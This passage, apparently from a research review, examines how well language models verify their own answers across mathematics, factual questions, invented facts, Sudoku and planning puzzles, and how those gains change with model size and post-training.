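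Prompts with both twenty examples and the comparison samples gave the best Brier score on every task. The paper's summary graph, which shows that filtering by P(True) helps larger models more, uses these prompts. Its trend therefore applies to models that were shown several of their own attempts, and the gain may grow at a different rate when a model judges an answer without seeing its other attempts.

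### Pairwise ratings and finer scores

Newer methods try to fix two of these weaknesses, having nothing to compare an answer with and giving too many answers scores near the top of the scale. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate two of their own solutions side by side, each from 1 to 10. They also tested having models rate each solution alone and choosing the one with the highest score. Both methods used the same scale, so the difference in results should come from the comparison.

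One argument is that isolated ratings suffer from "calibration collapse", because a model with nothing to compare against has no stable standard for a score such as 7 and often overrates plausible mistakes. A comparison can also show the model exactly where two solutions diverge, and so where to look for an error.

Their tournament gives more weight to clear wins. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum for near-ties. An answer that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6 gets weights of 6/9 and 1/9, so its weighted share of wins is 6/7, or about 86%, even though it won only half its comparisons. A single loss doesn't eliminate an answer. Each answer gets a minimum number of comparisons, and then the program pairs answers with similar results. For 16 answers, this might take 32 comparisons, while comparing every pair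 would take 120.

On code and mathematics, pairwise rating improved the accuracy of the selected answers by up to 10% over isolated ratings, and it remained more accurate when both methods had the same compute budget. The knockout in Song and colleagues' experiment was much less dependable, possibly in part because its models had no post-training or because it recorded only which answer won.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, address the crowding of marks by using the probability of every possible mark:

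score = sum over all marks of (probability of the mark × its value)

For example, a model might assign a mark of 5 a probability of 95% for one answer and 55% for another, with the remaining probability on 4. The answers tie if each is scored by its most likely mark, which is 5 for both, but their expected scores are 4.95 and 4.55.

They illustrate this with two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up a database query, only one of which succeeded. In 100 evaluations by Gemini 2.5 Flash on a five-point scale, the successful attempt's most likely mark was higher 12 times and tied 88 times. Its expected score was higher 69 times, and 77 times with a 20-point scale. Part of this gain comes from counting ties as failures. If each tie had been settled by a coin toss, using the most likely mark would have picked the right attempt about 56 times.

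The treatment of ties matters even more in another of their tests, where GPT-5.5 rated pairs of attempts at command-line tasks. Its whole-number scores ranked 74.9% of pairs correctly and tied on 10.9%. When Gemini read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied finer scores, accuracy rose to 80.1% with no ties. Breaking the original ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 80.4%, so the finer scores did little more than break ties here.

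We don't yet have a trend with pretraining compute for either method. Singh and colleagues saw similar benefits in GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion parameters, but two post-trained models aren't enough to establish a trend. Kwok and colleagues use "scaling" verification to mean adding score levels, repetitions and criteria. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier in all of those experiments, mostly to judge other models' work. Calculating expected scores for base models of several sizes would take fairly little compute, and it might separate many of the answers that now all score 10.

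### A hidden ability, or partly a skill with the format?

A poor format might hide an ability the model already has. Alternatively, following the format might be part of the ability, so that a model that can't write a useful check also can't verify its answer any other way.

Qwen-1.5 14B seems to have an ability to check its answers that one format hides. Filtering hurts it in that format and helps it in the other three, even though its weights are the same in all four. Anthropic's "none of the above" result also suggests hidden ability, because the model in that study could make the required judgments when the question was asked in another form.

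Qwen-2 0.5B gains 3.39 points from the probability format but only 0.21 from the yes/no format and 0.64 from the score format. For Qwen-2 72B, all three gains are between 2.0 and 2.6 points. The small model evidently has some information about which of its answers are right, but mostly fails to use it when it has to write a justification, as the yes/no and score formats require. Part of the rising trend under these formats is therefore probably due to larger models writing better checks. Song and colleagues also found that the gains from different formats tend to correlate more strongly in larger models, which would fit with the format being less of an obstacle for them.

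But written reasoning can produce a model's judgment rather than just report it. A model may discover that $13 is wrong only by adding up the bill again. If it is too weak to do that reasoning, a better prompt can't reveal its judgment, because it hasn't made one. The small model's gain from the probability format doesn't settle whether it had already checked the answers, because it might simply give a higher probability to answers that it finds familiar.

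As a simple control, researchers could give models of every size absurd answers in each format, such as $4,000 for the teas and cake. A model that accepts these is having trouble with the format, because the error is easy to spot. Researchers could also briefly fine-tune each model on the layout of a check, using questions so easy that the training teaches almost nothing about finding mistakes. If the small models then caught up, or if the four trends became more alike, the models already had some ability to check answers that the original formats didn't measure. If the differences remained, they would reflect how well the models carry out the check itself.

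Probes on the models' activations could test this more directly. For the probability format, a probe would try to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question when the model gives its verdict. If it succeeded in Qwen-1.5 14B, the activations contained the information, but the format didn't elicit it. For the reasoned formats, the test would compare probes before and after the written justification. If only the later probe can distinguish the answers at every model size, then the model found the error by writing the check.

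## Factual questions, where self-filtering gains almost nothing

Self-filtering gained almost nothing on factual questions at any model size, whereas its gains on mathematics grew with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues tested it on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark and counted an answer as correct if it matched one of the accepted answers. The table shows the Qwen-2 family's results on these questions and on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, under the same probability format. All gaps are in percentage points.

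| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy, Natural Questions | GV-gap, keeping the top fifth | GV-gap, cut-off at 0.8 | GV-gap on GSM8K, keeping the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.51% | −0.06 | −0.05 | 3.39 |
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.27 |
| 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 | −0.05 | 4.66 |
| 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 | −0.05 | 2.38 |

On Natural Questions, accuracy rises more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the gain from self-filtering never reaches one point. Expressing the gain as a share of the remaining errors brought out a trend in mathematics, but it doesn't here. Even for the 7B model, which has the largest gain, self-filtering removes only about 1% of errors.

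Across all 21 models, the largest gain is the 0.79 points in the table, and 17 models lose accuracy with the fixed cut-off. When the filter keeps the top fifth of answers, all seven Qwen-1.5 models lose accuracy, by as much as 1.99 points at 14B. The paper describes all the gaps as near zero, which slightly understates the Qwen-1.5 losses.

The Llama-2 row looks misprinted. It lists accuracies of 25.52% at 7B, 41.00% at 13B and 29.09% at 70B, and 29.09% is also the figure for Qwen-2 7B. The 13B and 70B figures may have been swapped, or one of them may come from the wrong row. The row can't support any claim about model size until someone checks it against the original results. The main finding doesn't depend on this row, since the other five families show the same lack of improvement.

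For Natural Questions, Song and colleagues report results only for the probability format, which is erratic. But on GSM8K that format worked well for several models that gained almost nothing on Natural Questions. Llama-3.1 70B gained 6.77 points on GSM8K and 0.44 on Natural Questions, and Yi-1.5 34B gained 6.23 and 0.24. So the format probably doesn't fully explain the small gains on factual questions, although these base models might do better on them if they could reason before judging.

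### Good scores on trivia, little gain from choosing

The null result seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiments on TriviaQA, which also asks for facts. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) and P(IK) both helped predict whether a model was right. However, P(IK) is the same for every answer to a question, and much of P(True)'s success may come from reflecting which questions a model tends to get right.

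If this explains the conflict, models should also gain little from choosing among their own answers on TriviaQA itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran nearly this test. Each model wrote several answers to a question at temperature 0.7, then was asked to pick the best one from a new prompt that listed them. The researchers compared the accuracy of the picks with that of an answer drawn at random from the same list, so knowing which questions are easy gave the model no advantage. The table shows the results for base models.

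| Base model | Random answer | Model's pick | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% | −16.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 45.2% | 46.6% | 1.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.4% | 43.1% | −2.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 1.1 |

The best of these models gained 3.2 points out of a possible 46.8, so the prediction holds fairly well. Larger models did better in both families, and Jiang and colleagues saw a similar tendency among stronger models in general. But the gains don't keep growing, since GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1 points and the stronger GPT-4-turbo gained only 0.2.

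The result for Llama-2 7B is strange. The answers were in random order, so a habit of picking the first option, for example, wouldn't explain it. The researchers scored a reply that named no valid option as if the model had picked its worst answer, which could lower the figure. But they say such replies often made up less than 5% of the total, so this model must have produced far more of them than usual or somehow tended to pick its wrong answers.

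Choosing among answers was not clearly harder for factual questions than for other tasks. On GSM8K's math problems, the scores of the three Llama-2 base models changed by −0.6, 0.0 and +2.2 points, no more than the two larger models gained on trivia. Across four tasks, Jiang and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in only 2 of 56 comparisons, both on TriviaQA. This is some evidence against the idea that facts are uniquely hard to verify, but TriviaQA also had by far the most questions, which makes small gains easier to detect.

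Separating the two kinds of discrimination therefore removes most of the conflict. Anthropic's models still may not have gained as little, since Jiang and colleagues used different models and a different prompt. We would need to know how often P(True) ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same trivia question.

### Does a model either have a fact or lack it?

Song and colleagues suggest that verification adds little on trivia questions because a model can answer one only if its training included the fact. A student who never learned the capital of Mongolia can't work it out or check whether a guess of "Darkhan" is right.

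That could make filtering useless in two ways. Knowledge might be all-or-nothing, so that a model's 128 answers to a question are either all correct or all wrong. Or a model that has only partly learned a fact might generate a mix of correct and wrong answers and score them about equally. The GV-gap is zero in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues have evidence that lists containing both right and wrong answers are common on TriviaQA. They replaced the wrong answers on each list with correct answers to other questions, so that a list of possible inventors might now contain a river. The models' picks became much more accurate than random choice. This could only happen if many of the original lists were mixed, because a list of only right answers has nothing to replace and a list of only wrong answers still has no right one to pick.

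So the models often failed to choose a right answer that was available. The replacement shows that the difficulty of choosing depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. It doesn't show that the models could already identify the right answer, because a model can reject a river as the answer to a question about an inventor without being able to identify the inventor.

Two older models gained more from choosing. Flan-T5 XXL went from 28.7% to 34.5% on TriviaQA, and Flan-UL2 from 52.7% to 56.9%. Both learned to restore missing pieces of text during pretraining, while the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues warn that the training data and other details also differed, so the pretraining objective may not be the cause. Still, Flan-T5 XXL's gain of nearly six points suggests that checking a fact can sometimes add something to recalling it.

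It remains unexplained why the other models gain so little when their answers differ. Even a verifier with no more information than the generator should help a little if it favours the generator's most frequent answers. Suppose a model answers each of many questions one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, and the more frequent answer is right for 60% of the questions and the other answer is right for the rest. A randomly sampled answer is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while always keeping the more frequent answer gives 60%.

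A near-zero gap on Natural Questions could mean that such questions are rarer there than on TriviaQA. The most frequent answers may also be less reliable than in this example, or the probability of "Correct" may not follow the model's own preferences. Large gains on some questions and equally large losses on others could also cancel out in the published averages.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues added explanations to the solved examples in the prompt, the post-trained Llama-2 models still gained nothing on TriviaQA, with differences of −0.3, −0.3 and −1.8 points from the smallest model to the largest. All three differences were slightly worse than without the explanations. However, these models are old and had little training in reasoning.

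### Recognising invented facts before producing them

A model might also recognise an answer that it can't produce at all. This is hard to test with real facts, because researchers rarely know how often a given fact appeared in training. *The Future of Facts* used 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models from four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). They worded each fact ten different ways in the training data, but never as a question. During training, they asked the models to name the cure, and to judge whether a given cure was right, once with the correct cure and once with a wrong one.

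The verification score is the average of the share of true candidates the model accepted and the share of false ones it rejected, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%. Control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, tested whether the models were just linking the invented name to every disease. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its starting level.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. This is plausible because a verifier only has to choose between two replies, while a generator has to get every token of an unfamiliar name right. More training usually closed the gap between the two abilities, but it never did so in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss did not reflect these changes and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

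The researchers describe three regimes of exposure. With too little exposure to a fact, a model can neither recognise nor produce it. With somewhat more, it can recognise the fact but not produce it reliably. With enough, it can do both. The thresholds differ between models, so the same number of mentions can put two models in different regimes.

Later training can reopen the gap between producing facts and verifying them. The researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above its floor. Verification held up better in larger models and in models that had first trained longer on the invented facts. A model may therefore still recognise many facts that it can no longer state.

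When the researchers changed a fact by rewriting the training sentences, the models soon began giving the new answer instead of the old one. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The new sentences didn't state that the old answer had become false, and real news often doesn't either. A model could therefore tell one user that the new answer is right and another that the old one is.

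### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The researchers then looked for the same regimes in commercial models from OpenAI and Google. They couldn't control these models' training data, so they used subjects with different amounts of public coverage. S&P 500 closing prices get the most, NBA scores less, and winning lottery numbers very little. The events ran from 2002 to 2024, and the researchers assumed that recent ones had more coverage online.

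The models generally moved through the regimes in the expected order. They could both produce and verify the facts for recent, well-covered events, but for many older events they could only verify them or do neither. They never fully reached the last regime on lottery numbers for any year. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented facts, because the researchers couldn't count the models' exposure to each fact and inferred it from the subject and date.

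NBA games from around 2013 fall in the middle. GPT 5.4 with low reasoning effort gave the right score for 50% of them. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim separately. If its two judgments are independent, it accepts the true score and rejects the false one 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time, and does the reverse 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or rejects both.

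The next table gives averages over the three subjects, again with low reasoning effort. The researchers classify the smaller models in each family as distilled, meaning the developer trained them to imitate a larger model.

| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts a true candidate | Rejects a false candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
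| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

The smaller models are generally worse at both producing and verifying facts, but the drop is larger for production. They rarely produced a correct fact that the largest model in their family had missed. The smaller Gemini models are also more inclined to accept candidate answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about equally good at accepting true candidates and rejecting false ones, while Flash Lite accepts 78% of true ones and rejects only 56% of false ones. GPT 5.4 has a similar bias at every size.

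More reasoning did not help the models recall facts. When the effort was raised from low to medium, GPT 5.4's production accuracy stayed at 45%. It accepted more true candidates (90%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%). GPT 5.4 Mini changed more, with its acceptance of true candidates rising from 71% to 91% and its rejection of false ones falling from 54% to 43%. Much of the extra reasoning seems to have gone into finding reasons to accept candidates. Flash Lite instead lost its bias towards yes, but its overall verification accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

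### A large gap can coexist with no gain from filtering

These results need not contradict the null result on Natural Questions, because the two studies measure different gaps. Song and colleagues measure how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own answers. *The Future of Facts* subtracts a model's accuracy at producing facts from its accuracy at judging candidates that the researchers supply.

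The subtraction can give a large gap even when the verifier is useless. GPT 5.4 Nano produces 0% of the facts and has a verification accuracy of 39%, so its gap is 39 points, the largest of the six models. But a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The researchers define a corrected score that subtracts the accuracy of trivial guessing, but the gaps they report by model size don't include the correction. A gap that "widens" with distillation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that verification has improved. For GPT 5.4 and its smaller versions, the gap widens while verification gets worse.

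A model that is good at checking supplied answers may still not benefit from checking its own. If GPT 5.4 had a 50% chance of giving the right score for each 2013 game, and judged its own scores as well as it judged supplied ones, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. This 37-point GV-gap would be far larger than any on GSM8K.

There are two reasons to expect a much smaller gain from self-filtering. First, the model may average 50% because it always gets some games right and always gets the others wrong, which leaves nothing to filter. Second, the researchers made the false candidates by changing scores at random by up to 10 points, and the model is more likely to judge a wrong score correct if it wrote that score itself.

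A test on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, supports the point about plausibility. The researchers gave models false claims about which song held a certain rank in a given week. The song named was either a random one from the top 10 or one that had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of rejecting the claim were about 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks than for random ones. The effect was strongest for adjacent weeks.

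Self-filtering faces a more basic obstacle when a model can recognise a fact but can't produce it. The gap between verification and production is then at its largest, but the model's samples contain few or no right answers for a filter to keep. The verifier still helps a user who supplies the right answer. So the same kind of knowledge can produce a large gap in one study and none in the other.

*The Future of Facts* offers another explanation for the null result: models had already seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough to produce and verify them equally well. That fits poorly with the Qwen-2 family's accuracies of between 6.5% and 41%, since these models still got most of the questions wrong. A mixture of facts the models had learned well and facts they hadn't learned fits better. Self-filtering would gain little on either kind, though few facts could fall in between, where it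 might help.

### More exposure can open the gap and then close it

If exposure determines whether a model can recognise a fact and whether it can produce it, more pretraining should first open a gap between the two abilities and then close it. Across a whole benchmark, whether more pretraining widens or narrows the gap should depend on how often each fact appears in the training data.

Suppose a model can recognise a fact after 100 mentions and produce it after 1,000. In the smallest training set, facts A, B and C appear 3, 30 and 300 times. Each larger set has ten times as much text as the one before and mentions each fact ten times as often.

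| Size of training set | Mentions of A, B and C | Facts recognised | Facts produced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 30, 300 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 30, 300, 3,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 300, 3,000, 30,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3,000, 30,000, 300,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The model goes from producing none of the facts to producing two of the three, while the difference stays the same because rarer facts enter the middle regime as common ones leave it. On a benchmark of equally rare facts, the difference would rise and then fall. Neither pattern resembles the steady log-linear rise that Song and colleagues conjectured for mathematics, so there is no reason to expect that trend to hold for facts.

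The gain from filtering should follow a similar course but be smaller. Filtering can only help while a model sometimes produces the right answer and sometimes doesn't, which may be a short stretch of training for each fact. Even then, the verifier has to tell the right answer from the model's own plausible mistakes.

Compute can also increase without more exposure, because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. Larger models in *The Future of Facts* learned the invented facts in fewer passes, so extra parameters may act somewhat like extra exposure. But the study compared only two sizes per family, too few to show how the thresholds change with scale.

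The researchers point out that they added the facts after pretraining. Their training text was also unusually clean, with each fact stated outright in a short sentence. They think their method resembles the "mid-training" that developers increasingly do between pretraining and post-training, and they consider a test at pretraining scale an open problem. For such a test, researchers could scatter invented facts through the pretraining text at known frequencies, then have base models of several sizes filter their own answers.

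## Sudoku and logic puzzles, where only some large models improve

Only 3 of the 21 base models that Song and colleagues tested on Sudoku gained more than one point by filtering their own solutions. One of the three nearly tripled its accuracy, while two other models of about the same size got worse. The small number of gains is surprising because Sudoku should suit self-verification well. Everything needed to check a solution is on the page, whereas a model can check a fact only if it already knows it.

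### Why checking should be easier than solving

The puzzles had 4×4 grids, in which every row, column and 2×2 quadrant must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Generalized Sudoku, which allows grids of any size, is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every puzzle in a manageable time as the grids grow. Checking a solution stays easy because each cell belongs to one row, one column and one quadrant.

Here is an invented puzzle with seven given digits, next to a proposed solution:

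```
Puzzle       Proposed solution
1 _ _ 4      1 2 3 4
_ 4 1 _      3 4 1 2
2 _ _ 3      2 1 4 3
_ 3 _ _      4 3 1 2
```

The solution is wrong because the third column (3, 1, 4, 1) repeats 1 and the fourth (4, 2, 3, 2) repeats 2. The given digits are all still in place, and every row and quadrant contains 1 to 4.

The hardness result concerns how solving time grows with grid size, so it has little relevance to a grid that is always 4×4. There are only 288 valid completed grids of this size, so a program could try them all.

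It also doesn't show how often a language model makes mistakes when checking. The check above takes 19 steps: seven given digits, four rows, four columns and four quadrants. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, completes the check without error only 38% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 83%, so a small improvement in accuracy per step can make an error-free check much more likely.

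Mistakes in checking are especially likely to make a verifier misjudge correct solutions. A correct grid has to pass every step, so the verifier will reject it after a single false alarm. A wrong grid often breaks several rules, and the verifier needs to notice only one to reject it.

### Results on 288 puzzles

Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles, each with a unique solution. The models reasoned in writing when solving the puzzles and when checking the solutions, and the checking prompt stated the rules. The table shows all the Qwen-2 base models and some of the other models.

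| Base model | Accuracy | GV-gap (points) | Relative GV-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 | −0.15% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 | −0.61% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 | −0.01% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 | 20.81% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 2.67% | 0.07 | −1.25% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02% | 1.23 | 1.14% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.86% | −0.86 | −3.57% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63% | −0.84 | −36.12% |
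| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.11% | −0.19 | −4.52% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68% | 5.50 | 6.87% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.48% | −1.75 | −0.77% |

Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 2.5 points on GSM8K with a yes/no check. If the verifier was equally good on every puzzle, it must have accepted correct grids at a rate at least 3.6 times the rate for wrong ones. Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy started much lower and more than quadrupled.

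By a rough calculation, the standard error of the gain is about 2 points for Qwen-2 72B, 1.3 for Llama-3.1 70B and 0.7 for Qwen-1.5 72B. The first two gains are clearly real, but Qwen-1.5 72B's could be due to chance.

Being large is evidently not enough for a model to improve with filtering. Llama-3 70B has as many parameters as Llama-3.1 70B and solves about as many puzzles, but filtering halves its accuracy. Filtering reduces Llama-2 70B's accuracy to zero. Skill at solving the puzzles doesn't predict the gain either, since Yi-1.5 34B has the second-highest accuracy of the 21 models but loses 1.75 points.

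In Qwen-2 and Llama-3.1, the gain is near zero in the smaller models and large in the largest. Some model families therefore seem to improve suddenly past a threshold rather than steadily with compute. But Song and colleagues tested no Qwen-2 models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and no Llama-3.1 models between 8 and 70 billion, so the rise could still be gradual.

### One puzzle can move the relative gap by 34 points

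The relative GV-gap, which divides the gain on each puzzle by the room for improvement, is unstable here. If a model solves a puzzle 99% of the time and filtering lowers this to 0%, the relative gap for that puzzle is −99. This could happen if the verifier rejects every answer and the calculation counts that as zero accuracy.

The GV-gap then falls by 99/288, or 0.34 points. Calculating the relative gap means dividing the 99-point loss by the 1 point that accuracy could still have gained, which gives −9,900%. After averaging over 288 puzzles, this one puzzle lowers the relative gap by 34 points. If filtering had instead raised the puzzle's accuracy to 100%, the relative gap would have risen by only 0.35 points.

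One such puzzle could explain most of Llama-3 70B's relative gap of −36%, although the published averages are not enough to confirm this. The plain GV-gap is a better measure than the relative gap on this task.

### Missing ability or missing practice?

Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why most models fail, and acknowledge that their analysis is mostly post hoc. Checking a grid still takes some reasoning and planning, which smaller models may lack. Models have probably also seen many checks of mathematical work during pretraining, but few checks of Sudoku solutions.

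Llama-3 70B solved 74% of the GSM8K problems and Llama-3.1 70B 72%, yet only Llama-3.1 gained on Sudoku. A general lack of reasoning ability therefore doesn't explain the difference. Different exposure to Sudoku might explain it, but Meta has not published the training data. Trouble following instructions is probably not the main obstacle for Qwen-2 7B, because the instruction-tuned version gained only 0.13 points, while the instruction-tuned 72B model gained 22.97.

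Researchers could separate the two explanations by briefly training a small model on worked checks of completed grids, but not on solving puzzles. If filtering soon started to help, the model had mainly lacked practice at checking. If the model still made mistakes after many examples, it probably couldn't carry out the check reliably.

Researchers could also test the steps separately, for example by asking whether 3, 1, 4, 1 contains a repeat. If a model answers such questions reliably but fails the full check, it can apply the rules but has trouble combining the steps. Researchers could also change a puzzle's wording while keeping its logic, so that the model is less likely to have seen anything like it.

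### GPT-4 on planning puzzles

An older experiment comes close to this last test. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In Blocksworld, the model plans moves that rearrange blocks into a target layout. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem described in unrelated words, such as "succumb" for an action.

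GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans in Blocksworld and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld. Checking a plan takes the same logical steps in both, so the wording must account for much of the difference. This supports the idea that familiarity matters, although misleading names may also make the reasoning harder.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour. GPT-4 wrote an answer and checked it. If it rejected the answer, it tried again using its own criticism. For comparison, they also asked it the original question up to 15 times, stopping once a reliable program accepted an answer.

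| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks up to 15 answers | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 could often produce a correct answer within 15 attempts, but its own checks helped only in Blocksworld. A simple program can check a graph colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection, but GPT-4's criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist. It judged 72.4% of the proposed colourings correctly, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting them all.

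GPT-4 also saw its earlier attempts and criticisms, so these figures are not GV-gaps. A false rejection did more harm here than in a simple filter, because GPT-4 replaced a correct answer with a new attempt that was often wrong.

Stechly and colleagues argue that computational complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model, especially if it works more by approximate retrieval than by reasoning. The Mystery Blocksworld result fits that view but doesn't rule out models learning to check plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) attributes the early failures mainly to models' weak self-evaluation. In its method, the model goes through a plan and checks whether each action's conditions hold in the current state, without an external verifier.

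### Knights and Knaves at three model sizes

Qi and colleagues used Knights and Knaves, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers whose answers a program can also check exactly. They trained the Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

Each model wrote eight solutions to a training puzzle and checked each one 16 times. The researchers used a solution as a good or bad example only if a large enough share of the checks agreed. In another version, the model revised its solutions using its own feedback, and training favoured revisions that turned a rejected solution into an accepted one. The table compares both methods with training on correct labels. The figures for the model's own verdicts use the best of four agreement thresholds.

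| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own feedback and revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 1B model's small gain is doubtful because its accuracy fell at the other three thresholds. The 4B model gained more from its own verdicts than the 12B model did, but it also gained more from correct labels. The 4B model's own verdicts gave it 62% of the gain it got from correct labels, compared with 59% for the 12B model, so there is no sign of further improvement with size. With revision, however, the share rises from 72% for the 4B model to 87% for the 12B model.

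Training mostly made the 4B model more consistent on puzzles it could already solve. After one round, its single-attempt accuracy rose by almost ten points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.4%.

The small models judged solutions poorly before training. Qi and colleagues gave the verifiers 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. The 1B model accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones, and the 4B model accepted 26 and 21. Both results are hard to distinguish from chance with so few examples. The researchers see the rejection of correct solutions as an important bottleneck, because it leaves the model with fewer good examples to learn from.

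A larger model can check answers to these puzzles much more accurately, but its accuracy also depends on the prompt. With one general-purpose prompt, verification accuracy was 58% for the 4B model and 90% for a 27B model. With a prompt written for these puzzles, the 27B model scored 68%. The 4B model's verification accuracy on mathematics problems was about 81% to 89%. That would be consistent with more practice at checking mathematics, but the model also solves most of those problems, so a verifier that accepted nearly every answer would score well.

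Training on its own verdicts raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, also instruction-tuned, from 17.3% to 19.4%, while training on correct labels raised it to 30.6%. Its low starting accuracy and small gain fit the threshold of about 30% accuracy that Qi and colleagues suggested. But four models from two families are too few to establish that threshold, and their post-training makes it hard to attribute the differences between them to pretraining compute.

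### Reasoning models that check as they solve

More recent evidence suggests that verification helps on puzzles when the verifier is capable enough. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks, including Sudoku and 3SAT, in which a solver assigns true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. They measured the gain from verification as how much more often answers were correct when the verifier accepted them than overall. Gains were generally larger on Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

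The gains were small on every task when models judged their own answers. Because these comparisons average over verifiers of different sizes, they can't show whether the Sudoku threshold persists in newer models. The measure also pools answers to different puzzles, so some of the gain may come from recognising easy puzzles.

Reasoning models gained the least from checking their own answers, probably because they already check their work while solving. Across all nine tasks, Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model fixes a repeated digit before answering, fewer errors remain when it checks the answer separately. Its GV-gap can then be close to zero even if the model is good at checking Sudoku grids.

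## Chat, reasoning and frontier models

Almost all the models people use have been post-trained, so the base-model trend matters in practice mainly if it holds after post-training. The evidence that it does is fairly weak. Larger post-trained models generally judge answers more accurately, but they don't reliably gain more from filtering their own answers.

### Early results on chat models

Kadavath and colleagues examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The models were poorly calibrated, which didn't surprise the researchers because RLHF pushes a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on all three evaluations the researchers tried.

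With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The experiment therefore suggests that RLHF had made the models overconfident fairly uniformly, but it can't show whether RLHF changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also didn't test P(True) on these models' own answers. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature can't repair.

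Song and colleagues repeated part of their scaling experiment on three families of post-trained models. The relative GV-gap no longer rose with pretraining compute for Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K or for Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. It still rose for Llama-2-Chat on GSM8K, though that family has only three models.

In Qwen-1.5-Chat, even accuracy did not rise steadily with size. The relative gap tends to follow accuracy when the verifier stays equally good, so an irregular gap doesn't necessarily mean that verification got worse. Song and colleagues also note that the developers of some newer models, such as Llama 3.1, already include self-improvement in post-training, which could use up the gain before anyone measures it. In base models, a few rounds of self-training did use up the gain, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's size.

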